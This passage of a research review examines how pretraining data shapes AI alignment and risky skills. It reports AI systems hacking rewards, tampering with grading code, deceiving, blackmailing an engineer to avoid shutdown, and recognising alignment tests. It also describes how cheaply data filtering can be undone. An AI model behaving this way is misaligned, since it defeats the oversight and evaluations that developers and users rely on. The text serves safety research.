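The aligned documents had a very large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same form, so the trained model may have learned a fairly narrow rule, that an AI in this sort of dilemma picks the more responsible-sounding option.

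The misaligned documents had a much weaker effect than the researchers' term for it, "self-fulfilling misalignment", suggests. Each question had two options, so random choices would score 50%. The model trained on misaligned documents scored 51% on the article questions, so it had no real preference for misaligned actions. The documents seem to have erased a slight preference for aligned actions. They made no difference on the textbook questions.

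All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the model trained on aligned documents did so on 9%. This narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The model trained on misaligned documents now chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline, although it had done so more often before post-training. This may be because a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to target.

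Tice and colleagues also tested the effect of timing by training models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining or only in the last 1% of training. These models received about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as models given the documents throughout, yet their behaviour before post-training changed more. After post-training, the differences were small. Models given aligned documents throughout training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models given them only at the very end.

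The aligned documents lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 points. When training included them throughout, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the decline may be due to chance.

The researchers write that their metrics "reflect propensities rather than execution," so none of these numbers measures skill. A model that picks "make the successor loyal to me" from two options hasn't shown that it could build such a successor or hide what it had done.

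### Documents about reward hacking

A reward-hacking model earns a high score without doing what the user wanted, for example by padding a review with praise because longer praise scores better. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Anthropic, 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained pretrained models further on one of two sets of synthetic documents. One set describes a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often hacks its rewards, and the other describes a world in which it never does. Neither set contains demonstrations, so any change in behaviour comes from out-of-context reasoning.

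| Model | No documents | "Claude often hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The two sets mention reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so the documents' claims, and not merely their topic, must have caused the difference. A simple ablation of AI text would lack this useful control. But the second-largest model in the series didn't hack more after training on documents saying that Claude often hacks, and the smallest, which often failed to stay on task, didn't hack less after training on documents saying that Claude never does.

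One of the tests separates trying from succeeding. The model solves simple programming problems and could tamper with the code that grades its answers. Haiku attempted this in 0.02% of cases without any documents, and in 0.09% after training on the documents about frequent hacking. Only the second model ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases, or a third of its attempts. This might look like a gain in skill. But if the original model had been equally skilled, it would have succeeded about once in 15,000 cases:

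0.02% × 1/3 ≈ 0.007%.

Zero successes would be unsurprising at that rate, so the result is consistent with a change in propensity alone. The models' ability to write correct programs fell after training on the documents.

Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. It brought tampering back to about zero. It also removed the increase in deceptive behaviour, except after one kind of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Milder effects, such as telling users what they want to hear about politics, remained after some forms of post-training.

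Effects that seem to have disappeared after fine-tuning can also return, so two models that look the same at that point can still differ because of their earlier training. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on the documents and then applied supervised fine-tuning, which left very little reasoning about reward. After that, they ran reinforcement learning in a toy setting that encouraged hacking. The models that had first trained on documents about frequent hacking reasoned about reward substantially more than the others.

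### How far the effects carry

Two large developers have tried similar methods on their own models, with conflicting results.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with the synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues. Korbak, Raymond and their co-authors trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, trained another on the same amount of misaligned ones, and gave a third copy neither. They then trained all three to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering, with no safety training.

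The models still ranked in the expected order on the original two-choice questions, though the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. Models trained on the two sets of documents scored similarly on most tests of conversation, including one that measures deception in conversations resampled from ChatGPT traffic. On one benchmark, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they act as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming tasks.

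Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied scenarios where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained a base model on documents about the constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

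Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came largely from pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversation, so in an unfamiliar agentic task the model fell back on expectations about AIs learned from its pretraining corpus, probably from science fiction. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a similar scenario when the prompt gave the AI a different name. This fits their account, but nobody tested it by removing science fiction from the corpus. Adding good stories can improve behaviour whether or not bad stories caused the problem.

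The two companies' documents and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Anthropic wrote its documents about the character it wanted its model to have, while OpenAI used another group's fictional scenarios. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that identical fine-tuning could give two models different values, depending on the documents each had trained on beforehand. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust such effects are in a more controlled experiment, and shows how much they depend on the training that follows.

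Their models assign trading ships to routes. One version trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. So far, the documents had determined how the models interpreted ambiguous examples.

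The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following in the first model fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell from 92% to 46%. Yet the first model could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making money. Its choices alone would have suggested that almost nothing remained of the documents' contribution.

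Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning. Models that reasoned step by step sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable ship.

Baines and colleagues also found limits to learning from description. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the larger model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced examples of those two rules in the midtraining documents with descriptions of equal length. Text that only describes a behaviour seems to contribute less than text that shows it.

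### The objection that it could backfire

Variengien argued in *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (June 2026) that synthetic documents could do harm once models become more situationally aware. Language models are good at working out where a text came from, and some evidence suggests they give less weight to lower-quality documents. A capable model might therefore recognise that billions of tokens of stories in its training data were invented. The data would also include the familiar plot of a child who rebels after discovering that their parents raised them on a false picture of the world. A model that came to see itself as that child would distrust its developers and be more inclined to deceive them. Variengien calls the argument speculative and thinks honest training data would be safer.

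A commenter replied that there is no empirical evidence for this, and that a model without a good starting point seems more likely to resent its later training than a model with one is to resent its earlier training. The method also doesn't require lying, since developers can tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The commenter also cited a 2025 study by Slocum and others, in which the reliability of the stated source made little difference to whether models absorbed a document.

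Variengien agreed that developers should label the stories but was less impressed by the study, which used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in the alignment documents. The study also found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Beliefs implanted by any such documents might become brittle in a larger model with a more coherent picture of the world.

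Another reader doubted the mechanism, arguing that a model would have to be situationally aware while still training on the documents, or else recall them in detail much later, after training on many other kinds of synthetic text. By then, nothing in particular would make these documents stand out. Variengien answered that documents about the world differ from practice problems because they affect what the model treats as real.

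The evidence on whether source matters is mixed. In one of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, models learned to favour the more reliable of two sources, but the experiment showed this only for recalling descriptions, which is simpler than acting on them. On labelling, the Anthropic result supports the reply, because the stories that improved Claude's behaviour were clearly fictional. Current models can evidently learn from a story without taking it for fact. No one has tested whether a much more capable model would resent the exercise, and any test would have to detect distrust that the model might not express.

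### What reinforcement learning adds

The experiments so far tested how changing the text affected behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI in March 2026, instead follows a single model through later training, with its pretraining already fixed. The paper reports on a part of the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that rewarded capability and came before any safety training.

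In alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in such a test rose from 2% at the start of training to 20.6% at the end, although the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests the share stayed at zero throughout, so o3 wasn't calling everything an alignment test.

The researchers also counted a broader kind of reasoning they call metagaming, which covers any thought about grading, reward or oversight that goes beyond the story in the prompt, such as wondering whether a program has hidden tests. Metagaming became more common on both alignment and capability tests. In a scenario about falsifying records, it rose steadily while the amount of reasoning o3 did stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

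The measurements depend heavily on the scenario. In one test, o3 learns that a high score will block its deployment. Reasoning about evaluation increased during training in this version, but not in an otherwise identical version where a low score would block deployment. Later training, including safety training, also had uneven effects:

| Scenario | Metagaming late in capability training | In the released o3 |
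|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the drop in the second row means that the model stopped thinking about oversight or that it stopped writing such thoughts down.

A finished model's awareness therefore can't be attributed to its pretraining mixture alone. Every checkpoint of o3 came from the same pretraining, but the rate of recognising alignment tests differed tenfold between the first and the last. A difference that large between two companies' models might come from their corpora, their reinforcement learning or both, and equal rates wouldn't show that the corpora had contributed equally. Other stages of post-training may matter as well. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes features inside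 Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became more active during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content.

o3 presumably still learned what an alignment test is from pretraining text, because solving programming problems is unlikely to teach a model that. The 20.6% figure also covers only what the model wrote down, so remarks about being tested could rise tenfold without a tenfold rise in the ability to recognise a test.

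Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured the two separately, using checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and others. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the evaluation prompt, a(x⁻), from its activity on the real-user prompt, a(x⁺). Averaging the differences gives a direction:

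v = (1/16) · Σ (a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)).

The score of a new prompt is its activity projected onto this direction, a(x) · v / ‖v‖. A higher score means the model represents the prompt more like ordinary use. If the score is informative, a prompt from a real conversation should usually score higher than one from a benchmark. In every model, the score from the best layer ranked such pairs correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

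The distinction was already present in the Olmo 3 base models, before any post-training. Supervised fine-tuning sharpened it, and it then stayed almost the same. Open remarks about being tested were rare at every stage. The table shows the share of answers to an honesty benchmark in which a grader found any sign of them:

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
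| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference tuning | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The base models answered without writing out their reasoning, so they had fewer chances to mention a test. Within each model, the internal score hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. A model can therefore represent the difference between tests and ordinary use without mentioning it, and counting these mentions can miss what the model learned in pretraining.

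The internal measure may partly detect exam-like writing, because real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style. Distinguishing the two helps a base model predict text, since different text tends to follow each. A model could recognise an exam question without knowing that it is itself being tested, and Berglund and colleagues included that self-knowledge in their definition.

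### Skill after a change of text

No published experiment seems to have removed text about AI from pretraining and then measured situational awareness, or changed any pretraining domain and then measured skill at deception. In the closest result, which O'Brien and three colleagues reported in October 2026, models pretrained without information about subverting oversight knew much less about it but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. That lack of knowledge could make a model worse at deceiving its overseers, but a knowledge test can't show whether it does.

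In their deception results, Anthropic and OpenAI measured how often models deceive, but not component skills such as modelling another person's beliefs or keeping a false account consistent. Matlin and colleagues' unlearning experiments came closer to measuring the first of these skills, but unlearning text about social life did not affect performance on simple false-belief questions.

This gap also makes the behavioural results harder to interpret. Documents about aligned AI often describe safety tests, so a model trained on them may behave well because it recognises the test. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, both the aligned and the misaligned documents produced behaviour at least as good as the baseline on every conversation test. We would expect this result if both kinds of document made alignment more salient or the tests easier to recognise, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.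 The researchers list the effect on evaluation awareness as still to be measured, so a lower misalignment score could be a sign of greater situational awareness.

Tice and colleagues have released some of the models needed for a direct test, including the baseline and the filtered version, so a researcher could evaluate both on the Situational Awareness Dataset. At 6.9 billion parameters, they might well score at chance. If they did, the method of Heidari and colleagues could still show whether the filtered model distinguishes tests from ordinary use less clearly than the baseline does.

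A fuller experiment would apply the same reinforcement learning to both versions and measure them before and after. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they recognised tests at these rates:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| With text about AI | 2% | 20% |
| Without text about AI | 1% | 4% |

Text about AI would contribute 1 point before reinforcement learning and 16 points after it, so most of its contribution depends on the later training. An experimenter would need to test both the base models and the finished models to see this. Testing only the base models would suggest that the text hardly matters.

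## Whether capability could be budgeted domain by domain

If a developer knew how much each domain adds to a risky skill, it could choose a data mixture that keeps that skill low. Under a "capability budget" (a working name, since the idea has no settled term), the developer would pick the mixture with the best predicted scores on useful skills among those that keep the predicted score on a risky skill under a cap.

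In symbols, let r be the list of domain shares r₁ to rₘ, U(r) the predicted useful score, R(r) the predicted risky score and B the cap. The developer's problem is to

maximise U(r), subject to R(r) ≤ B, r₁ + … + rₘ = 1 and every rⱼ ≥ 0.

The developer could also divide the cap among the domains, for example by letting dialogue add at most 5 points to the risky score and fiction at most 3. Separate allowances would be easier to manage, but they only keep the total under the cap if the domains' combined effect is no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

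### A near-zero allowance for text about people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant proposed an extreme version of the idea in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They argued for more research on AI systems that don't model people, because a system that knows little about people would find it hard to manipulate them. In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a concrete version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal activity to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger noted that such a model might help cure diseases but couldn't help align later AI systems with people, because that work requires thinking about people.

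Two years after the essay, Garrabrant gave a different main reason in a discussion with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. He argued that an overseer may be able to tell whether a model is thinking about physics or about people, but that telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones is much harder, so it would be safer if the model did not think about people at all.

Shah replied that human oversight requires modelling humans. A system learns little about its graders if they check only its results, such as whether a predicted protein shape is correct, but it learns what they find convincing if they also grade its reasoning. Shah guessed, using figures he acknowledged were invented, that grading the reasoning might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system but by only 1% in a sales system. Without such grading, the system's thinking could become alien and hard to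 check. He also thought that learning to reason from scratch would be much harder than learning from people, and that a vastly superhuman system could learn about people quickly after training anyway.

Garrabrant agreed that the two approaches carry different risks and wanted research on both. In a budget, understanding people therefore belongs in both U and R. A cap low enough to prevent manipulation might also leave a model unable to follow its supervisors' wishes.

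A zero allowance would be hard to meet in practice, because even a word problem about splitting a restaurant bill contains some information about people, and so does the choice of which problems to include.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes another approach, which keeps text about people but changes how the model learns from it. Software would sort the training data into facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, and "communication acts", which record who said something and where. The model would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, instead of learning to continue the text. It would learn from a con man's letter that someone wrote those words, without being trained to write such letters. This might reduce the model's tendency to deceive, but it wouldn't cap its ability to do so, because accurate predictions require learning how people deceive each other.

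### What filtering can enforce

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the effect of removing nearly all pretraining text on a much narrower subject, biology relevant to weapons. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without that text. As a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge, they tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts.

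The filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 specialist documents. This search flags 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then selects which of these to remove. Both stages together used less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document.

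The filtered models kept their general abilities and learned much less of the target biology. The researchers had to design the test carefully, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions. When the models rated each answer separately and couldn't compare the options, the filtered ones scored at chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter removes. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

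But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. An agent that can search the web could therefore find much of what the filter removed.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to prevent models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology, the most closely related domain. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens, then either ignored the loss on those tokens during training or replaced them with a placeholder. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

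To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text:

slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss.

For the largest model, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. A slowdown of 7,000 is a smaller change in loss than it may seem, because loss falls slowly as computing grows. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, then cutting C by a factor of 7,000 would raise the loss by a factor of

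7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56.

That exponent is only an illustration, but the effect on test scores was large too. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They got slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. The larger the model, the further it fell behind one trained on unfiltered data on viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins hardly changed.

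### From facts to skills

Medicine and virology have recognisable vocabularies, and a small share of documents contains most of the relevant facts, but neither is true of planning or theory of mind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour.

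Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from few documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Planning fits neither category, because it is a capability rather than a propensity and no small set of documents teaches it.

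Filtering would probably limit some skills more easily than others. Everyday planning may be as hard to remove as simple arithmetic, which remained after the mathematics domain was removed. Recipes, travel blogs and divorce advice are full of such planning. Long plans look easier to limit, because Men and colleagues' models hardly ever completed one without long examples. Leaving out long trajectories might therefore limit an agent's skill at long tasks, at least until reinforcement learning provided the practice.

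Situational awareness looks like the best candidate for budgeting by domain, because part of it consists of facts. For example, a model can recognise a safety test more easily if it knows how developers build such tests. Rathi and Radford think their results would probably carry over to text about honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave) and about the monitoring of a model's reasoning. The October 2026 experiment on text about subverting oversight supports this for knowledge, but not yet for skill.

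If filtering could prevent a model from learning a skill, search tools might undo less of the effect than they would for facts. A model with a search engine can quickly look up a missing fact, but reading a web page on negotiation doesn't turn a poor negotiator into a good one.

### Building a budget

A developer could build a budget in six steps:

1. Choose the useful and risky scores. The risky score should measure capability, not propensity.
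2. Divide the corpus into domains.
3. Train many small models on different mixtures, including some that leave out a domain completely, and fit one mixture law to the useful score and another to the risky score.
4. Search for the mixture with the highest predicted useful score among those under the cap.
5. Leave a margin for error.
6. Train the full model, give it its post-training and measure the risky score.

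The following example uses invented numbers. A developer wants a better customer-service agent but is worried about skill at misleading people. The current mixture scores 60 on the useful test and 20 on the risky one, and the cap is 24. The developer can replace web pages that make up 20% of the corpus with code, dialogue or scientific text. Every percentage point of the corpus that changes over has the following effect:

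| New text | Useful score | Risky score |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Dialogue | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Scientific text | +0.2 | 0 |

There is only enough good code for 10 points. If c, d and s are the points of code, dialogue and scientific text, the developer has to maximise 0.4c + 0.6d + 0.2s while keeping 0.1c + 0.5d at or below 4. The best choices are:

| | No cap | Cap of 24 | Cap of 24 with a margin of 3 |
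|---|---|---|---|
| Extra code | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Extra dialogue | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Extra scientific text | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Useful score | 72 | 68.4 | 66 |
| Risky score | 30 | 24 | 21 |

The cap removes 3.6 useful points. The margin removes another 2.4 and leaves no room for extra dialogue, so better predictions would be valuable in themselves. The developer can also calculate the effect of changing the cap. Raising it from 24 to 25 would allow 2 more points of dialogue in place of scientific text, adding 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8 useful points.

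Existing methods already do much of what budgeting capability by domain would require. *MergeMix* (2026) avoids training a new model for every candidate mixture by averaging the parameters of existing models, weighted to match the mixture's proportions. It tests the merged models, fits a separate predictor for each capability, and lets the user define a function that combines the predictions. A user could write that function to reject any mixture predicted to exceed a risk cap. But the capabilities the paper mentions, such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, are ones developers want to increase.

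The form of the law matters as well. *CausalMix* (2026) also treats the choice of mixture as a constrained optimisation, in which the predicted gain is

θ₁ log r₁ + … + θₘ log rₘ,

where θⱼ is the estimated return on domain j. If all the returns are positive, the best share for each domain is θⱼ divided by the sum of the returns, so two domains with returns of 3 and 1 get 75% and 25% of the tokens. This formula would be a poor basis for a risk cap. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula can't predict what happens when a developer leaves a domain out.

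### Why credit doesn't add up

The example assumes that the effects of code and dialogue simply add up. Suppose instead that they reinforce each other, which raises the risky score by an extra 0.05 times the product of the code points and the dialogue points. The mixture under the cap of 24 would then gain 0.05 × 10 × 6 = 3 points and score 27. The model would exceed the cap even if both rows of the table were correct when the developer tested code and dialogue separately.

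When domains reinforce each other, it is also hard to say how much each one contributed. Suppose a model scores 0 on a risky test when trained without fiction or forum threads, 10 with either one, and 50 with both. Leaving out either one lowers the score from 50 to 10, so each seems to contribute 40 points, which adds up to 80 points when the total score is only 50.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team, solve this accounting problem. A domain's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds when the domains join the corpus one at a time, taken over every possible order. If fiction joins first it adds 10 points, and if it joins second it adds 40, so its value is (10 + 40)/2 = 25. The forum threads also get 25, and the total is 50, as it should be. For m domains, the formula is

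φⱼ = Σ [|S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)),

where the sum covers every set S of domains that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of domains in S, and v(S) is the score of a model trained on S.

The values add up, but they can mislead someone who uses them to decide what to remove. The table adds a second case, in which fiction and forum threads can replace each other:

| | Domains that reinforce each other | Domains that replace each other |
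|---|---|---|
| Score with fiction only | 10 | 40 |
| Score with forum threads only | 10 | 40 |
| Score with both | 50 | 50 |
| Apparent contribution of each when left out | 40 | 10 |
| Shapley value of each | 25 | 25 |

The Shapley values are the same whether the two domains reinforce each other or substitute for each other. But if the cap is 20, a developer whose domains reinforce each other can remove either one and reach a score of 10. If the domains substitute for each other, removing one leaves a score of 40, so the developer has to remove both. A developer who set each domain's allowance by its Shapley value would treat the two cases alike.

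Shapley values also take a lot of compute to calculate. With 24 topics, there are 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, possible sets. A developer could estimate the scores by sampling some of the orders or using a mixture law.

Capping the predicted score of the whole mixture therefore makes more sense than giving each domain an allowance. The law that predicts the score would need terms for interactions between topics, and 24 topics form 276 pairs. Most of those interactions may be negligible, but nobody has measured them for a risky skill. The estimates by Hamidieh and colleagues cover only ordinary benchmarks.

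### Domain borders, scale and repeated text

A budget for "dialogue" doesn't limit the conversations inside novels, court records and code comments. GPT-2 is an early example of a model learning a skill from another domain's documents. Rathi and Radford recount that its developers trained it on English documents, but it picked up basic French from the sentence or two that some of them quoted.

Classifying tokens instead of documents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but it also removes more harmless text and lowers the model's general performance. Their classifier detects medical content, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine.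 They suggest choosing text by its measured influence on the model instead, but attribution methods aren't yet accurate enough for this.

Even a perfect classifier would need a definition of the skill, and diffuse skills are hard to define. Most people would agree that "insert the catheter" is medical, but it is much less clear whether "she waited until he had left before opening the drawer" should count as strategic. That sentence involves planning, knowledge of what someone else can see, and probably deception, and almost every novel has thousands like it.

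Scale causes a different problem, because a model that stays within its budget at one size might exceed it at the next. Filtering becomes more effective in larger models by the usual measure, which is how far they fall behind unfiltered ones, but a budget caps the score itself, and that can still rise. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models that had seen no viral proteins in pretraining. The filtered models got 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement, presumably from what viral proteins have in common with other proteins. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that very large models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

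A domain's contribution can also change with the amount of training data. Hamidieh and colleagues trained models on D tokens, with and without code, and measured their loss on the HumanEval programming test. The part of the loss that more data can remove fell as D^(−0.45) with the full corpus, but only as D^(−0.18) without code. At those rates, ten times as much data would remove 65% of that loss with code and 34% without it. A developer who measured code's contribution in short training runs would therefore underestimate it for a long one.

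A developer can reduce this risk by fitting the laws at several sizes and testing the risky skill at intervals during the main run. If the score rises faster than the laws predicted, the developer can stop.

Repeated text can make a cut look larger than it is. Suppose a corpus has 1 billion distinct tokens of negotiation transcripts and the model trains on them four times. Cutting the domain's share of training by three quarters would still leave one pass over every transcript. Because models gain little from later passes, the skill might hardly change. The law should therefore count distinct text and repeats separately.

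The text that replaces a restricted domain can also run short. Chen and colleagues recommend limiting repetition when searching for the best mixture, instead of restricting the trial mixtures. The trial runs can then cover a wider range of mixtures, while the final mixture stays within the supply of text. A budget could include the same limits alongside the risk cap.

### Text that teaches useful and risky skills together

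A budget works only if some text adds more to the useful score than to the risky one. Suppose that the two always rise together, with λ risky points for every useful point. From starting scores of U₀ and R₀, the cap would then limit the useful score to

U ≤ U₀ + (B − R₀)/λ,

whatever the mixture. The budget would just be a way of training a weaker model.

Computer security may come close to this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the open questions about filtering, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps with the knowledge needed to defend it. The paper also lists as open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from text that a filter has correctly approved as harmless. This seems almost certain for planning, since a model that can organise a wedding for 200 guests has most of the planning skill it would need to organise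 a fraud.

Smaller domains might help separate the skills. For example, accounts of successful scams could make a model better at deceiving people without making it much better at customer service, even if dialogue in general improves both. When finer divisions don't help, a developer can limit access instead. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer wouldn't need to train the second model from scratch, because most of the effect of filtering comes early in training. Adding the missing text later would be fairly efficient for the developer, though still expensive for an attacker.

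### Training after the mixture is set

A mixture law predicts the effect of pretraining, but later training can restore what the mixture left out. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. About $80 of computing was enough to restore even the largest model's performance at predicting viral sequences. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

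That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the harder part, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. The scarcity of text would be a much weaker defence for social and strategic skills, because anyone can download novels, forum arguments and books on negotiation, while good text on engineering a virus is hard to find.

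Estimates of how hard it is to restore restricted knowledge also depend on how well researchers simulate an attack. *DETER* (2026), which concerns methods that make such knowledge harder to restore, cites evidence that better fine-tuning settings can make safeguards look much less durable. It also cites Rathi and Radford's finding that masking the loss on medical tokens works less well if it starts later in pretraining. A developer therefore couldn't pretrain on everything and rely on a budget applied only during midtraining.

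Keeping a model's parameters private prevents outsiders from fine-tuning it freely, but the developer's own post-training can still raise the risky score, much as reinforcement learning made o3 mention alignment tests more often. A budget should therefore cover post-training. The developer could fit the risk law to models that have gone through a short version of post-training, and apply the same filters to the fine-tuning data. Filters can't control what a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the developer would also have to consider the risky skill when choosing tasks and rewards.

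### The smallest experiment that would validate a budget

No published study has set a cap on a strategic or social skill, chosen a pretraining mixture to meet it and then checked the result. Such an experiment should begin with a skill that affordable models have to some degree. Understanding what negotiators want and believe would be suitable, because the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 does this better than chance but far from perfectly, so its score could rise or fall. Programming and tool use could serve as the measure of useful capability. The researchers would write new questions so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

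The researchers would start by training models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, 24 topics require 75 runs. Some of these runs should leave out two related domains together, such as fiction and forum threads, to test whether they reinforce or replace each other. The researchers would then fit the two laws, choose a cap and publish their predictions for a larger model before training it.

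They would then train models with about 7 billion parameters in three ways, with three random seeds each:

- The unrestricted model uses the mixture with the best predicted useful score.
- The budgeted model uses the best mixture under the cap.
- The control uses the unrestricted mixture but stops training early, when its useful score has reached that of the budgeted model.

The control is essential because a weaker model usually scores lower on everything, including risky skills. If the control and the budgeted model scored the same on risky skills, less training would have worked as well as the budget.

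All nine models would go through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers would test the risky skill before and after this training, clearly instructing the models to do as well as possible. For the budget to pass, the budgeted model's score would have to stay under the cap after training and be clearly lower than the control's. If the score were lower than the control's but over the cap, the laws would be good enough to choose between mixtures but not to guarantee a limit.

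The cost would be substantial but not prohibitive. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens needs

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 550 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²² calculations.

At the speed and price Maiwald and colleagues assume, this takes about 19,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and costs about $75,000. Nine such models would cost at most $675,000, and the 75 small ones about $2,000 each. The total before post-training would be roughly $825,000, less than a third of the estimated cost of the largest Olmo 3 model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow, and suggests that tracing risky capabilities to particular training examples could help developers choose safer data. Here, attribution could cut the cost by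 showing which of the 24 topics to vary most, provided the final comparison still used retrained models.

To test how durable the limit is, the researchers could also fine-tune the budgeted models on ordinary novels and conversations and count the tokens needed to match the unrestricted models. If a few million were enough, the budget would have only delayed the skill.
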